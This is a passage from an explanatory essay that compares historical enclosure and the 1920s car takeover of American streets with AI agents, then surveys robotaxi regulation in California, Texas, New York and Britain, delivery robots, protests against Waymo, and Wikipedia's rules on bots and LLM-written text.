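| By number of landowners | 9% (2 of 22) |
| By number of households | 2% (2 of 82) |

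If consent is counted by value, the two large owners can enclose the parish against everyone else's wishes. The *Inclosure Act 1836* would have stopped them, because it required two-thirds "in Number and Value". But it would not have helped the sixty households, because it counted only people with a legal interest in the land or in rights over it.

Parliament had counted people before, in the *Inclosure Act 1773*, which let three-quarters of the occupiers "in number and value" set the rules for farming the open fields, with the owners' consent. A smallholder therefore counted as a person in decisions about how to farm the fields, but only as the owner of 10 acres in decisions about whether to enclose them. Value also mattered after an enclosure act had passed. The *Corton (Wiltshire) inclosure and allotment of lands Act 1828* let the "Majority in value" of the owners, measured by their land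 tax, choose a replacement commissioner.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose weighting votes by stake. Weighting them by land value looks a little similar but can give the opposite result. A smallholder whose only cow grazed on the common might have had more to lose than a squire had to gain from another field, yet in the example his vote counted forty times as much as hers.

### Whether enclosure worked

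Arthur Young, an agricultural writer of the time, argued that enclosure raised wheat yields by 50%. Modern estimates range from almost no increase to nearly 50%. The effect is hard to estimate because parishes chose whether to enclose, so a simple comparison of enclosed and open parishes can mislead. Those with the most to gain had the most reason to petition for enclosure, while many others had already fenced some of their land by private agreement.

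Heldring and colleagues tried to solve this by using the element of luck in whether Parliament passed a bill. They compared about 3,641 parishes around 1830, of which Parliament had enclosed 1,163. Bills often failed on procedural details, and some groups of local MPs seem to have been more lenient than others. To estimate this leniency for each parish, they calculated how often petitions had succeeded in nearby parishes that probably faced similar MPs. If leniency was unrelated to the quality of local farming, any link between leniency and higher yields should be due to enclosure.

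By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. It also raised the Gini coefficient for land, which runs from 0 (equal holdings) to 1 (one person owns everything), by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74. But the 45% applies to parishes where lenient MPs could determine whether enclosure happened. For an average parish, the estimated gain was 75–78% smaller, or about 10 or 11%. Enclosure also brought new roads and merged scattered strips, so Heldring and colleagues caution that they did not measure the effect of private ownership alone.

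The economic historian Robert Allen found little or no gain from enclosure. In data on 231 farms that Young recorded on a tour between 1768 and 1770, enclosed farms were no more productive overall and had lower crop yields. In later work, Allen put the gain in wheat yields at 1.9%. Rents did rise with enclosure, which he interpreted as a sign of growing inequality rather than better farming. Heldring and colleagues object that nobody knows how Young chose his farms, except that he apparently met the farmers at York horse races. The criticism is fair, but their own result depends on an assumption about MPs that they can test only indirectly. Enclosure probably raised yields, but the size of the gain is still in dispute.

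#### Who lost

It is clearer that small landowners fared badly. In a 2023 Cato Institute brief, the same three economists cite research showing that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open. Neeson found that in many enclosed parishes two-thirds of commoners sold land or gave up rented holdings, twice the proportion in neighbouring open parishes.

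Historians disagree about how much labourers lost. Humphries, in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, estimated the value of common rights from the prices of the rights themselves, of products such as fuel, or of similar goods. She argues that the rights mattered a good deal to working families. Women and children used them most, so enclosure weakened women's economic position within the family and made whole households more dependent on wages. But Leigh Shaw-Taylor, in *Parliamentary enclosure and the emergence of an English agricultural proletariat* (2001), examined ten settlements in the south and east Midlands and found that most labourers had no common rights to lose. They may both be partly right, because Shaw-Taylor was mainly concerned with the right to graze a cow, and many people who could not keep a cow may still have gathered fuel.

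That distinction affected compensation, because the commissioners paid for rights that people could prove. According to the Oxford case study, the landless received nothing.

Many commoners resisted. In Northamptonshire, opponents spoke up in Parliament or sent counter-petitions against most of the bills that eventually passed, and some people destroyed the new fences. The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", carried out under rules that property owners had made. The Oxford case study calls corruption endemic and describes how Viscount Bolingbroke tried to enclose King's Sedgemoor to pay his gambling debts while an apparent friend chaired the committee, but Heldring and colleagues report that most historians now think there was little corruption. Even an honest procedure could be unfair, because MPs had to be landowners and large landowners had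 most of the say.

### How cars took over American streets

American streets in the 1920s are a closer precedent for robotaxis, because cars displaced other users while the streets remained public. *Street Rivals* (2007), by the historian Peter Norton, describes how people had walked wherever they liked, sold goods from pushcarts and let their children play in the road. By custom, anyone could use a street as long as they did not endanger or obstruct others. Judges mostly agreed. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York judge who said in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could restrict or withdraw.

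Norton says in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that by then motor vehicles were killing about 17,000 or 18,000 Americans a year, and that three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. Newspapers and juries tended to blame drivers, and many people wanted slower cars.

In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring a speed governor on every car, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and other businesses campaigned against it. They said it would drive visitors away, and pointed out that a driver could still coast downhill at any speed. In November 1923, 92,427 people voted against the law and 14,012 voted for it. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that opponents spent $7,365.50, about five times as much as supporters, whose budget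 came entirely from one man. Car accidents killed 103 people in the city that year and 157 in 1929.

#### The invention of jaywalking

The petition frightened the car industry into changing how people thought about streets. One of the industry's tools was the word *jaywalker*. A "jay" was an unsophisticated person from the country, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. In Grand Rapids, Boy Scouts gave cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. In a New York parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown who was playing a jaywalker.

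The industry also influenced the news. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the large carmakers, gave newspapers forms for reporting accidents. It analysed the completed forms and sent its conclusions back for publication. Before he had received any forms, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, said that pedestrians caused most accidents. By late 1924, a New York traffic magistrate had noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents.

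Los Angeles turned the new attitude into law. In 1924 a commission dominated by car interests hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, to write a traffic code, and the city adopted it. From January 1925, pedestrians downtown had to use crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club paid for much of the publicity, and at first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders to make bystanders laugh at them. Other cities copied the code. By 1930, most people agreed that streets were mainly for cars.

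Norton denies that a democratic majority chose this. The Cincinnati vote is a difficulty for him, because money alone is unlikely to explain a defeat of more than six to one. But voters there rejected one device, and nobody asked them whether pedestrians should lose the right to cross where they liked.

### The second enclosure movement

James Boyle, a law professor, argues in *The Public Domain* (2008) that the expansion of intellectual property is a "second enclosure movement", an idea he had developed in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003). Patents and similar rights had spread to gene sequences, business methods and collections of facts, which anyone could previously use freely.

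One of his examples is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*. Doctors developed a valuable cell line from a patient's spleen and received a patent on it. The California Supreme Court decided that the patient had no property interest in the cells, partly because giving patients such rights might slow research. Like a landless villager, the patient had contributed to something valuable but had no legally recognised title to it.

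Boyle accepts for the sake of argument that enclosing land increased production, but he thinks the case for enclosing information is weaker. Information is not rivalrous, so ownership is not needed to prevent overuse. The usual argument for ownership is instead that authors need payment to create anything. But new work builds on old work, so each new property right may discourage some creators while rewarding others.

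Nana Nwachukwu, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, applies the comparison to social media platforms in *We are in a digital version of the enclosures* (2026). In her account, English landowners once had duties to commoners, and enclosure left them with control but no duties. She thinks that platforms are now giving up their responsibilities in the same way. She collected more than 565 user requests to Grok, an AI system that answered publicly on X, for sexualised images of women. She also objects to Meta's decision to end its fact-checking programme and rely on users to moderate one another.

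Her comparison explains what is wrong with a company that keeps its power over a space but stops looking after it. It explains less convincingly how the company got that power, because X and Facebook were private businesses from the start and their users never had enforceable rights like a commoner's right to graze a cow. She wants a clear record of who controls each part of an AI system, so that regulators know whom to hold responsible, and this remedy does not depend on how companies got their power.

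### The enclosure argument about AI agents

None of these authors makes quite this argument about AI agents, but one can state it in four premises:

1. People already use a space by custom.
2. A new user makes their use costly or impossible.
3. Control of the space passes to a few.
4. Nobody asks the earlier users or pays them.

The conclusion that the newcomer has acted wrongly also depends on the moral premise that it is wrong to take away a customary use without consent or compensation, even if the change is lawful and productive. A defender of enclosure might reply that more grain fed more people. But if enclosure was as productive as Heldring and colleagues estimate, the landowners could probably have afforded to pay the people who gathered fuel, which makes it harder to excuse giving them nothing.

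| Premise | Robotaxis | Forum agents | Shopping agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary use | People walk, cycle and cross | Members answer one another and moderate | People shop for themselves at human speed |
| It becomes costly or impossible | Not so far for safety, but the cars take up road space | Yes, once moderators cannot keep up | Yes for scarce goods such as tickets |
| A few gain control | A few companies run the fleets, but governments make the rules | Not usually | Possible later |
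| No consent or payment | Mostly true | True if the agents are secret or uninvited | True for rival buyers, but not for sellers who accept agents |

For robotaxis, the second premise is the weakest. Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and pedestrians lost most of their freedom in the roadway a century ago. The premise would be much stronger if cities imposed new duties on pedestrians for the cars' benefit, such as fining people who step in front of one or requiring them to carry a beacon. Los Angeles changed its rules this way, so residents have good reason to watch for such proposals. They also have reason to care who compiles the accident figures, although independent researchers have broadly supported Waymo's.

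Norton extended his argument to driverless cars in a later book, *Autonorama*. Human Transit's *The Old, Old Idea of High-Tech Cars* (2023) quotes his view that data can help people pursue their goals but that people must choose the goals first. Crash statistics can help a city judge whether robotaxis are safe, but the city still has to decide whether to use a kerb for pick-ups, a bus lane or café tables.

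Forums easily satisfy the first two premises. Members built the space, and a few dozen agents can take up all of the moderators' time. But the third premise usually fails. If hundreds of people send agents, nobody gains control and everyone's use gets worse, which is closer to Hardin's overgrazed pasture than to enclosure. Control could still pass to a few if readers began asking an AI company's product for answers it had learned from the forum. Members might then leave, and the company would have the readers but nobody to write new answers.

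In markets, the argument depends mostly on how the use of agents develops. A person who loses concert tickets to a faster agent has lost something she could once compete for, though she never had a right to win. Agents still make only a small share of purchases. If a few companies' agents came to make most purchases, those companies could influence which shops people saw, and the third premise would be true.

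### Where the comparison breaks down

Some historians are reluctant to use the word "enclosure" so broadly. McDonagh and Daniels (2012), in *Enclosure stories*, warn that applying it to every kind of privatisation can make it meaningless. They also show that enclosure in England was less sudden than is popularly believed. For example, Northamptonshire parishes kept paying people to catch moles and sparrows for decades after the common fields had gone. McDonagh and Griffin are similarly wary of histories that rely on the "closing of the commons".

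People can be kept out of a shared space without a fence, so the fact that AI agents put up no fences is a less important difference from enclosure than it seems. The danger of fast cars kept children off American streets as well as a fence could have. Software can also restrict people without a visible barrier. Garrido-Merchán notes that an AI company can let people use a model through an interface while withholding the model itself.

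Unlike a field, information can also be copied. An agent that reads a forum's old answers leaves them available to everyone else, so reading alone encloses nothing. But moderators' time is still limited, and the ability to copy existing answers does not ensure that people will write new ones.

English commoners lost the use of land, most of which already belonged to someone else, and pedestrians similarly lost the use of streets in the 1920s. Because roads remain public property, voters and officials can still change the rules. A state can bar robotaxis from a road at short notice, whereas a parish could hardly restore its open fields after building new roads and planting hedges. This advantage may shrink over time. American cities first changed their ideas about who belonged in the street and then rebuilt the streets for cars, which made the change much harder to reverse.

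The most important difference is that agents let new people use the shared space. A blind person who cannot drive can travel alone in a robotaxi, and someone who cannot type may be able to post through an agent. Enclosure may have made bread cheaper, but it did not open the land to people who had been unable to use it. A city that banned robotaxis to protect existing road users would keep these new users out. Their gains are a good reason to admit the cars, though the company should still compensate anyone it makes worse off.

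### The charge against platforms

Supporters of users' agents can reply that the platforms are the enclosers. Under the delegation principle, a platform that blocks a user's authorised agent takes something from her. Boyle complains about laws that protect "digital barbed wire", meaning technical locks on information, even when the locks prevent uses that copyright allows. A website that blocks shopping agents might likewise stop a customer from comparing prices that anyone may read.

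The four premises fit some platforms fairly well. People have long visited websites with whatever browser, ad blocker or screen reader they liked. Blocking an agent makes some of those visits slower and leaves the platform in control. The platform seldom asks its users first or pays them. The charge of enclosure would be most persuasive against a huge marketplace that banned other companies' shopping agents while promoting its own.

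The comparison with enclosure is weaker where the customer can easily come in person. Using agents is too new to be an old custom, and a customer whose agent is barred has usually lost a convenience but can still enter herself. The exception is a customer who cannot use the site without an agent, since a ban could shut her out as completely as a fence would.

The charge is weaker still against a small forum whose members vote to keep agents out. English commons were never open to everyone, and villages limited how people could use the pasture. Members who exclude agents to protect their moderators' time are doing much the same.

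A hosting company would act more like an enclosing landowner if it blocked its members' agents and then sold one AI company exclusive access to the members' answers. The two companies could settle the terms between themselves, as the owners of most of a parish's land once could, and the members who wrote the answers would have no vote.

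## Public roads: city, state and national rules for driverless vehicles

A robotaxi company needs a government's permission to operate on public streets, and it cannot buy exclusive use of them. Many disputes about driverless vehicles are partly about which government should give that permission. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls. States license drivers and decide who may use their roads, and cities mostly have whatever powers their state allows them. A higher level of government can bar a lower one from making its own rules on a matter, which is called *preemption*.

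### California's two permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the route to the first permit under rules that the department adopted in April and is phasing in:

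1. The company tests its cars with a safety driver for at least 50,000 miles.
2. It tests them without one for at least another 50,000 miles.
3. It applies for a deployment permit and submits a *safety case*, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

Companies must also state in the application the cars' *operational design domain*, the places and conditions they can handle, such as types of road, speeds and weather. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death, according to Huneycutt (2026) in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, the CPUC's ruling on Waymo's latest expansion. A company that wants to cover a larger area has to apply to the DMV again.

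The required 50,000 miles of testing are too few to measure how often a driverless car will hurt someone. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have a crash that injured a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. The test can reveal that a car mishandles ordinary junctions, but for the risk of injury, much depends on how closely the DMV examines the safety case.

The CPUC's permit mainly concerns the people inside the car. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, companies in its pilot programmes may not charge passengers, and a company that wants to charge needs deployment permits from both agencies. For driverless rides, it must also write a passenger safety plan that explains how riders will find the right car and reach the company during a trip, what the company will do about a hostile person outside, and how it will protect disabled riders.

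| Body | What it decides | What it considers |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Whether, where and in what conditions the cars may drive | Risk to everyone on the road |
| CPUC | Whether the company may charge for rides | The DMV permit, insurance and passengers' safety |
| Airport | Whether the cars may serve the airport | Whatever the airport thinks relevant |
| City | Whether to clear an area during an emergency | Immediate public safety |

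Cities cannot refuse robotaxi service, but local officials can respond to specific incidents. Under the April rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that the cars must stay out of, for example during a fire, and companies must direct cars already inside to leave within two minutes. Police can also send a company a formal notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, such as by making a dangerous turn.

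Driverless deployment services already need an airport's consent to operate there. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a CPUC commissioner's proposal from September, would let driverless pilot services carry passengers at airports for the first time, but only with each airport's written permission. These rules show that the state can accommodate a local veto where the local body manages a limited area. Cities are a harder case, because an airport is a single destination, while a ride across Los Angeles County may pass through several cities. Still, a city might reasonably ask for similar control over pick-ups outside a school or beside a trolley line.

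### San Diego's objections

The CPUC's commissioners voted in August 2023 on Waymo's first application to run a paid driverless service, in San Francisco. Staff have reviewed Waymo's later expansions as a technical matter, checking whether the revised passenger safety plan meets the commission's existing rules.

In early 2026 San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs buses and trolleys, and its taxicab committee protested against an expansion that would bring Waymo to their area. MTS feared that stalled cars would block its vehicles, and pointed to a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also said that Waymo would harm the taxi industry, which MTS regulates, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether such services come to them. The committee added that taxis face local oversight and that drivers would lose their jobs to a rival without such oversight.

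The CPUC received 29 responses in favour, including ones from the National Federation of the Blind of California, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the California Bicycle Coalition and several chambers of commerce. The supporters mostly expected fewer crashes, less drunk driving and easier travel for disabled and older people. Waymo replied that the commission had already considered local vetoes and rejected them because they would lead to rules that varied from place to place.

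Staff approved the expansion on 14 August. Huneycutt ruled that the protests were attempts to reopen the commission's original 2020 decision on paid services. Huneycutt also ruled that questions about safe driving belonged to the DMV, and those about local control to the commission's general rulemaking, which was still under way.

Each part of this answer is defensible. Staff should not invent a new policy for one applicant, and a company that has met the published requirements can fairly expect a permit. But the DMV had approved the larger area in November 2025, two months before Waymo filed the letter that San Diego protested. A San Diego resident who wanted to object to paid driverless rides in principle while the commission was still deciding would have had to speak up in 2020, six years before the service reached her city. The worry about trolleys differed from the other objections because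 it concerned a local danger that a transit agency understands well, and somebody should have answered it before the cars arrived.

San Diego's council took a different approach in September, unanimously passing a resolution calling for more safeguards around robotaxis. Driverless taxis had recently made headlines for impeding first responders (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In November, after the state's freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials again asked for more control (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). These appeals put pressure on the state, but neither the DMV nor the CPUC has to act on them.

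### The freeway restriction

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

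On 11 November, the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The order restricts Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Rides on ordinary streets continue.

This was the second time in six months. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May after several cars drove into closed sections of road. It then updated its software and filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such cases. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the rides resumed at the end of July. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV's spokesman said the November incidents had happened despite the earlier restrictions and corrections.

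Waymo responded by also suspending freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. It continues to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. To resume freeway rides in California, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. The DMV has set no timetable for its decision.

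#### Permission that the state can withdraw

The restriction is a good example of reversibility. The DMV acted six days after the first incident, before anyone was injured, and put the burden of proof on the company. It also targeted the part of the service that had gone wrong. If it had suspended the whole deployment permit, the CPUC's authorisation would have lapsed automatically and every paid ride in the state would have stopped. The power to impose narrower limits is valuable because officials may hesitate to act if their only option is to shut down the whole service.

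Waymo's overall safety record did not settle the matter, and it should not have. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that the company's software and cars keep changing, so its older safety data may not apply to its current cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a company that wants to expand should be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. That demand may be too strict if delay leads to more deaths, but his first point applies to freeways too, since millions of safe miles on city streets are poor evidence of how a car will handle a closed lane at freeway speed.

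The cars returned in late July, and a little over three months later the same kind of failure endangered road workers again. The power to withdraw a permit protects people only if officials also test the repair properly before restoring the permit.

The order named road workers as people at risk but gave neither them nor their unions a role in judging whether Waymo had fixed the problem. The public learned of the order on 17 November, six days after it took effect. Nobody consulted residents either, though some neighbourhoods probably have more robotaxis passing through now that trips must use surface streets instead of freeways.

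Regulators should not wait for a public meeting to remove a dangerous car from a freeway. Letting it return is much less urgent, so the DMV could first publish Waymo's evidence and take comments for a few weeks. Unions representing service workers proposed stricter requirements to the CPUC for permits it has suspended, including approval by state and local agencies before a service resumes. Baker's proposal instead lets CPUC staff reinstate a permit once the DMV has restored its own permit and the company has shown that it resolved the problem. A local veto at that stage could punish a company for reasons unrelated to the fault, while a comment period would not.

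### Minneapolis and New York

A city with the power to regulate driverless cars can make the service uneconomic without banning it. Minneapolis took up an ordinance on human monitors in 2026, and the effect of any such rule depends on where the monitor has to be. If each car must carry a monitor who costs $25 an hour, and the car gives two rides an hour, the rule adds $12.50 to the cost of every ride. A robotaxi then has most of the costs of an ordinary taxi.

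A human monitor on board can help a confused passenger and move a stalled car away from a fire engine, which benefits third parties as well as riders. Supporters can also say that monitors keep jobs that would otherwise disappear. But the Uber crash in Tempe showed how badly people watch a machine when they almost never have to intervene. A rule requiring enough remote staff to answer within 30 seconds, and someone who could reach a stalled car quickly, would address most of the safety problem at a much lower cost. It would not save many driving jobs, and a council that wants to protect those should say so openly.

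In New York, the state government has kept commercial robotaxis out. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited services outside New York City in January 2026, but withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Opponents included the Transport Workers Union and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

Opponents raised both jobs and safety, and their concern about jobs doesn't discredit their concern about safety. A driver who fears for his income may still be right that a car handles a crowded street badly. But the safety argument has to be judged on the evidence, and the evidence so far favours Waymo's cars on city streets, so refusing them probably also leads to more injuries.

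New York's taxi drivers have a stronger financial claim than most workers who face a new competitor. The city limited the number of taxis by requiring each to carry a medallion, which it sold at auction. Many drivers borrowed heavily to buy one before app-based services destroyed most of its value. The city owes these drivers some consideration before it opens the market further, because it sold them access on the basis that competition would be restricted. This is a reason for debt relief or a slow introduction of driverless vehicles, but not for a permanent ban.

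### Texas and the bills in Congress

A 2017 Texas law bars cities and other local bodies from regulating how automated vehicles operate. For several years the state itself required little more than insurance, registration and the ability to obey traffic law. A 2025 law requires commercial driverless services to get state authorisation, which officials can suspend or restrict if the vehicles endanger the public. Companies must also give the state a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the vehicles.

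A dispute in Austin showed the effect on local bodies. In November 2025 the school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including several times after a software update. The district knew the bus routes and the most dangerous hours, but it could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined and kept working on the software, and it later issued a recall.

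Preemption prevents a patchwork of vehicle standards and stops towns from blocking through routes. A rule that keeps driverless cars away from school buses for a few hours a day would cause neither problem. A company could add the restriction to its maps without altering its cars.

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own rules for the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. States would have kept their powers over registration, insurance and traffic. The Senate never passed it. A 2026 House bill with the same name would combine similar limits on states with a national requirement for a safety case.

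Supporters argue that federal engineers are better placed to assess driving software than fifty separate agencies, and that conflicting state rules would slow down safer cars. This is persuasive for brakes and sensors, but a driverless car's software is also its driver, so rules about performance are hard to separate from rules about traffic. California told Waymo that its cars could not return to the freeway until the company proved they can recognise a construction zone. The state could call this a rule about who may use its roads, and the company could call it a rule about how an automated system performs. If a federal law didn't make clear which kind of rule this was, a state might have to win a lawsuit before it could do what California did in six days. Any such law should therefore say explicitly that states may restrict a service that has become dangerous.

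### Britain's consent requirement

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, national authorities decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A company that wants to carry passengers in such a vehicle can then apply for a separate permit, which replaces the ordinary rules for taxis, private hire cars and buses.

The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The principles must also aim to make roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. California requires that a car not pose an unreasonable risk, but leaves officials to decide what to compare it with.

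The permit scheme gives local bodies a power that San Diego lacks. If a service resembles a taxi or private hire service, ministers can grant a permit only with the consent of the licensing authority for each area the service would cover. In London that authority is Transport for London, which answers to the elected mayor, and in most of England it is the local council. Services that resemble buses have a separate consent rule. Ministers must also consult the emergency services and the traffic authorities that a service would affect. When deciding whether to grant a permit, they must consider what they would learn from it about serving older and disabled passengers. A permit lasts at most five years.

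This is close to the division of labour that the arguments about local control support. Engineers judge the car nationally, and a body that local voters can influence decides on the service. But licensing authorities mostly deal with taxis, so they may hear more from drivers and passengers than from pedestrians. Their consent also covers only passenger services, so a private owner could bring an authorised self-driving car into a town that had refused every robotaxi company. A service that crosses several boundaries needs consent from each authority, which gives each one some power to delay the rest of the service.

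The government decided in June 2025 to bring the permit scheme forward so that small pilots could start from spring 2026. It expected to put the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027. Waymo chose London, as did Uber with the British company Wayve. Starting small fits van de Poel's condition that experimenters should expand slowly, as long as the authorities can still refuse the full service after seeing the results.

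### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

Sidewalk robots that deliver meals and parcels are slower and lighter than robotaxis, but they are a harder case. They travel through space that cities set aside for pedestrians, and many of the people they inconvenience cannot easily step out of the way.

Several American states have admitted delivery robots to sidewalks by treating them much like pedestrians. A 2020 Pennsylvania law classifies the robots as pedestrians and lets them weigh up to 550 pounds unloaded and travel on sidewalks at up to 12 miles per hour, about four times walking speed. This classification is convenient because operators know which traffic signals apply to their robots. But it is a poor argument for a robot's right to be there, since people are allowed on sidewalks because they need to get around, and the company could send a courier instead. The classification also does not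 limit how many robots one company may send.

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed while she was crossing a busy road. The lights were about to change, and she was stuck in the street until she forced her way past. A person who could walk would have stepped onto the kerb beside the robot and might have forgotten about it.

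Such complaints recur because a robot can leave too little room for a wheelchair. On a sidewalk four feet wide, a robot two feet wide leaves two feet, and a wheelchair user needs about three. Most walkers are delayed by a second or two, but the wheelchair user cannot use the route at all. The average inconvenience would therefore be very small even though the robots shut some people out. Disabled people may also benefit from cheap deliveries, and a fair policy should count that. But someone who cannot get off the road has much more at stake than a customer who gets a cheaper lunch.

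Some cities have restricted robots more than others. San Francisco decided in 2017 to allow only a handful of robots, with permits and mostly in industrial areas. Toronto banned them from sidewalks in 2021 after its accessibility committee asked it to. In Chicago, thousands of people signed a petition in late 2025 asking the city to pause its robot trial until it published data on safety and access.

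A ban on delivery robots is easier to justify than a ban on robotaxis, because there is no comparable evidence that delivery robots prevent serious injuries. They may still help by replacing cars that double-park or couriers who ride on the sidewalk. A city that wants to find out could limit the robots to wide sidewalks, require them to keep clear of kerb ramps, and cap their number. It should let disabled residents test them first and publish their findings. If the robots cannot leave room for a wheelchair, the city should remove them, even if the deliveries are popular.

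### Cones and fires

Some people have opposed driverless cars with force or obstruction instead of petitions. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting orange traffic cones on their hoods, and the cars stayed put until someone removed the cones. The Verge's *The future of self-driving cars in California will be decided today* mentions the protest as part of the growing opposition that had delayed the CPUC's vote on paid services by a month. City officials urged the commission to reject the services because the cars had blocked roads. The commission approved them, and the Teamsters (2023), a union that represents many professional drivers, complained that it had ignored nearly 70 incidents reported by the city.

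The protesters had a hearing, but neither they nor the city had any power over the outcome. People who expect officials to file their objections and carry on have less reason to object politely, and placing a cone on a car takes little effort. Obstruction is therefore a useful warning that a procedure may not be working, especially when the elected city government has made the same complaint and lost.

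It is a weak excuse for stopping a car, because that can block a bus or strand the car's passenger, and the people affected didn't make the policy. Arson is far worse, and the motive is often unclear. A crowd burned a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and people burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests about immigration raids. Some of those involved may have hated robotaxis, while others may have burned the cars just because they were expensive and empty.

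Protests do not show what most residents think. A few dozen people can stop many cars, and 29 organisations can write letters of support, but both groups are self-selected. Waymo's half a million rides a week reflect only its passengers' views. Even a large petition can mislead, as it did in Cincinnati, where residents petitioned for speed governors but voters heavily rejected them. A city that wants to know what most residents think has to survey a representative sample or hold a vote.

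## Online communities: rules made by volunteers

The decision whether an agent may stay on a forum or an online encyclopedia is mostly up to volunteers, who also have to find it, check its work and repair any damage. Nobody needs a government permit to send an agent to these sites.

### What volunteers run out of

Wikipedia has unlimited room for articles but a limited number of people willing to check them. Its page on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text, describes an informal social contract in which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others need not "clean up after them". LLMs make it easy for editors to break this contract.

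AI agents' output is slow to check. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes an article about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, that contained AI-written passages citing real German and French publications. The passages went off topic, and the French source was about a different creature. To check passages like these, which a model can produce in seconds, a volunteer has to find two publications and read them in two languages.

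Trust is becoming scarce for a related reason. Editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject. Sage Ross, an experienced editor quoted in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), says that plausible AI text has made this signal unreliable. Ross finds that models often get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source. A quick reader is unlikely to notice such errors, so editors must either check far more or trust newcomers less.

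### How Wikipedia admits a bot

Wikipedia has long allowed programs called *bots* to do routine work such as reverting vandalism. Wikipedia's bot policy sets out the procedure:

1. *Application.* An editor in good standing describes exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast, and links to discussions showing that other editors want the task done.
2. *Named operator.* The bot has its own account, whose name shows that it is automated. Its page identifies the operator's account, and the operator must answer questions and repair any damage.
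3. *Trial.* A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers whom the community has approved, usually authorises a short trial. The operator reviews the edits, and the bot runs slowly enough for others to check them too.
4. *Community review.* Other editors comment on the request and the trial.
5. *Approval and flag.* If the group approves the task, a senior volunteer gives the account a "bot" flag. This relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.
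6. *Removal.* Editors can ask for a re-examination, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of approval. Administrators can block a bot that exceeds its approval. Approval also lapses if both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years.

Each approval covers a stated task. The policy normally prohibits some tasks, such as unsupervised spelling correction, because an apparent mistake may be a name or part of a quotation.

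This procedure puts most of the work on the person who wants the bot. It also gives other editors more say than San Diego had over robotaxis, since they can object before approval and reopen the decision later. But it works only if the operator applies and the task is narrow enough to describe. The group could predict almost nothing about a bot's edits from an application to "write good articles about AI."

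### The rule on AI-written text

Since 20 March 2026, a separate guideline has prohibited editors of the English Wikipedia from using large language models (LLMs) to generate or rewrite article content. The previous version barred only using them to write new articles from scratch. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions, which let editors ask an LLM for basic copyedits to their own writing and use one to translate articles from another language. Editors must review any copyedits themselves, and the model may not add content of its own.

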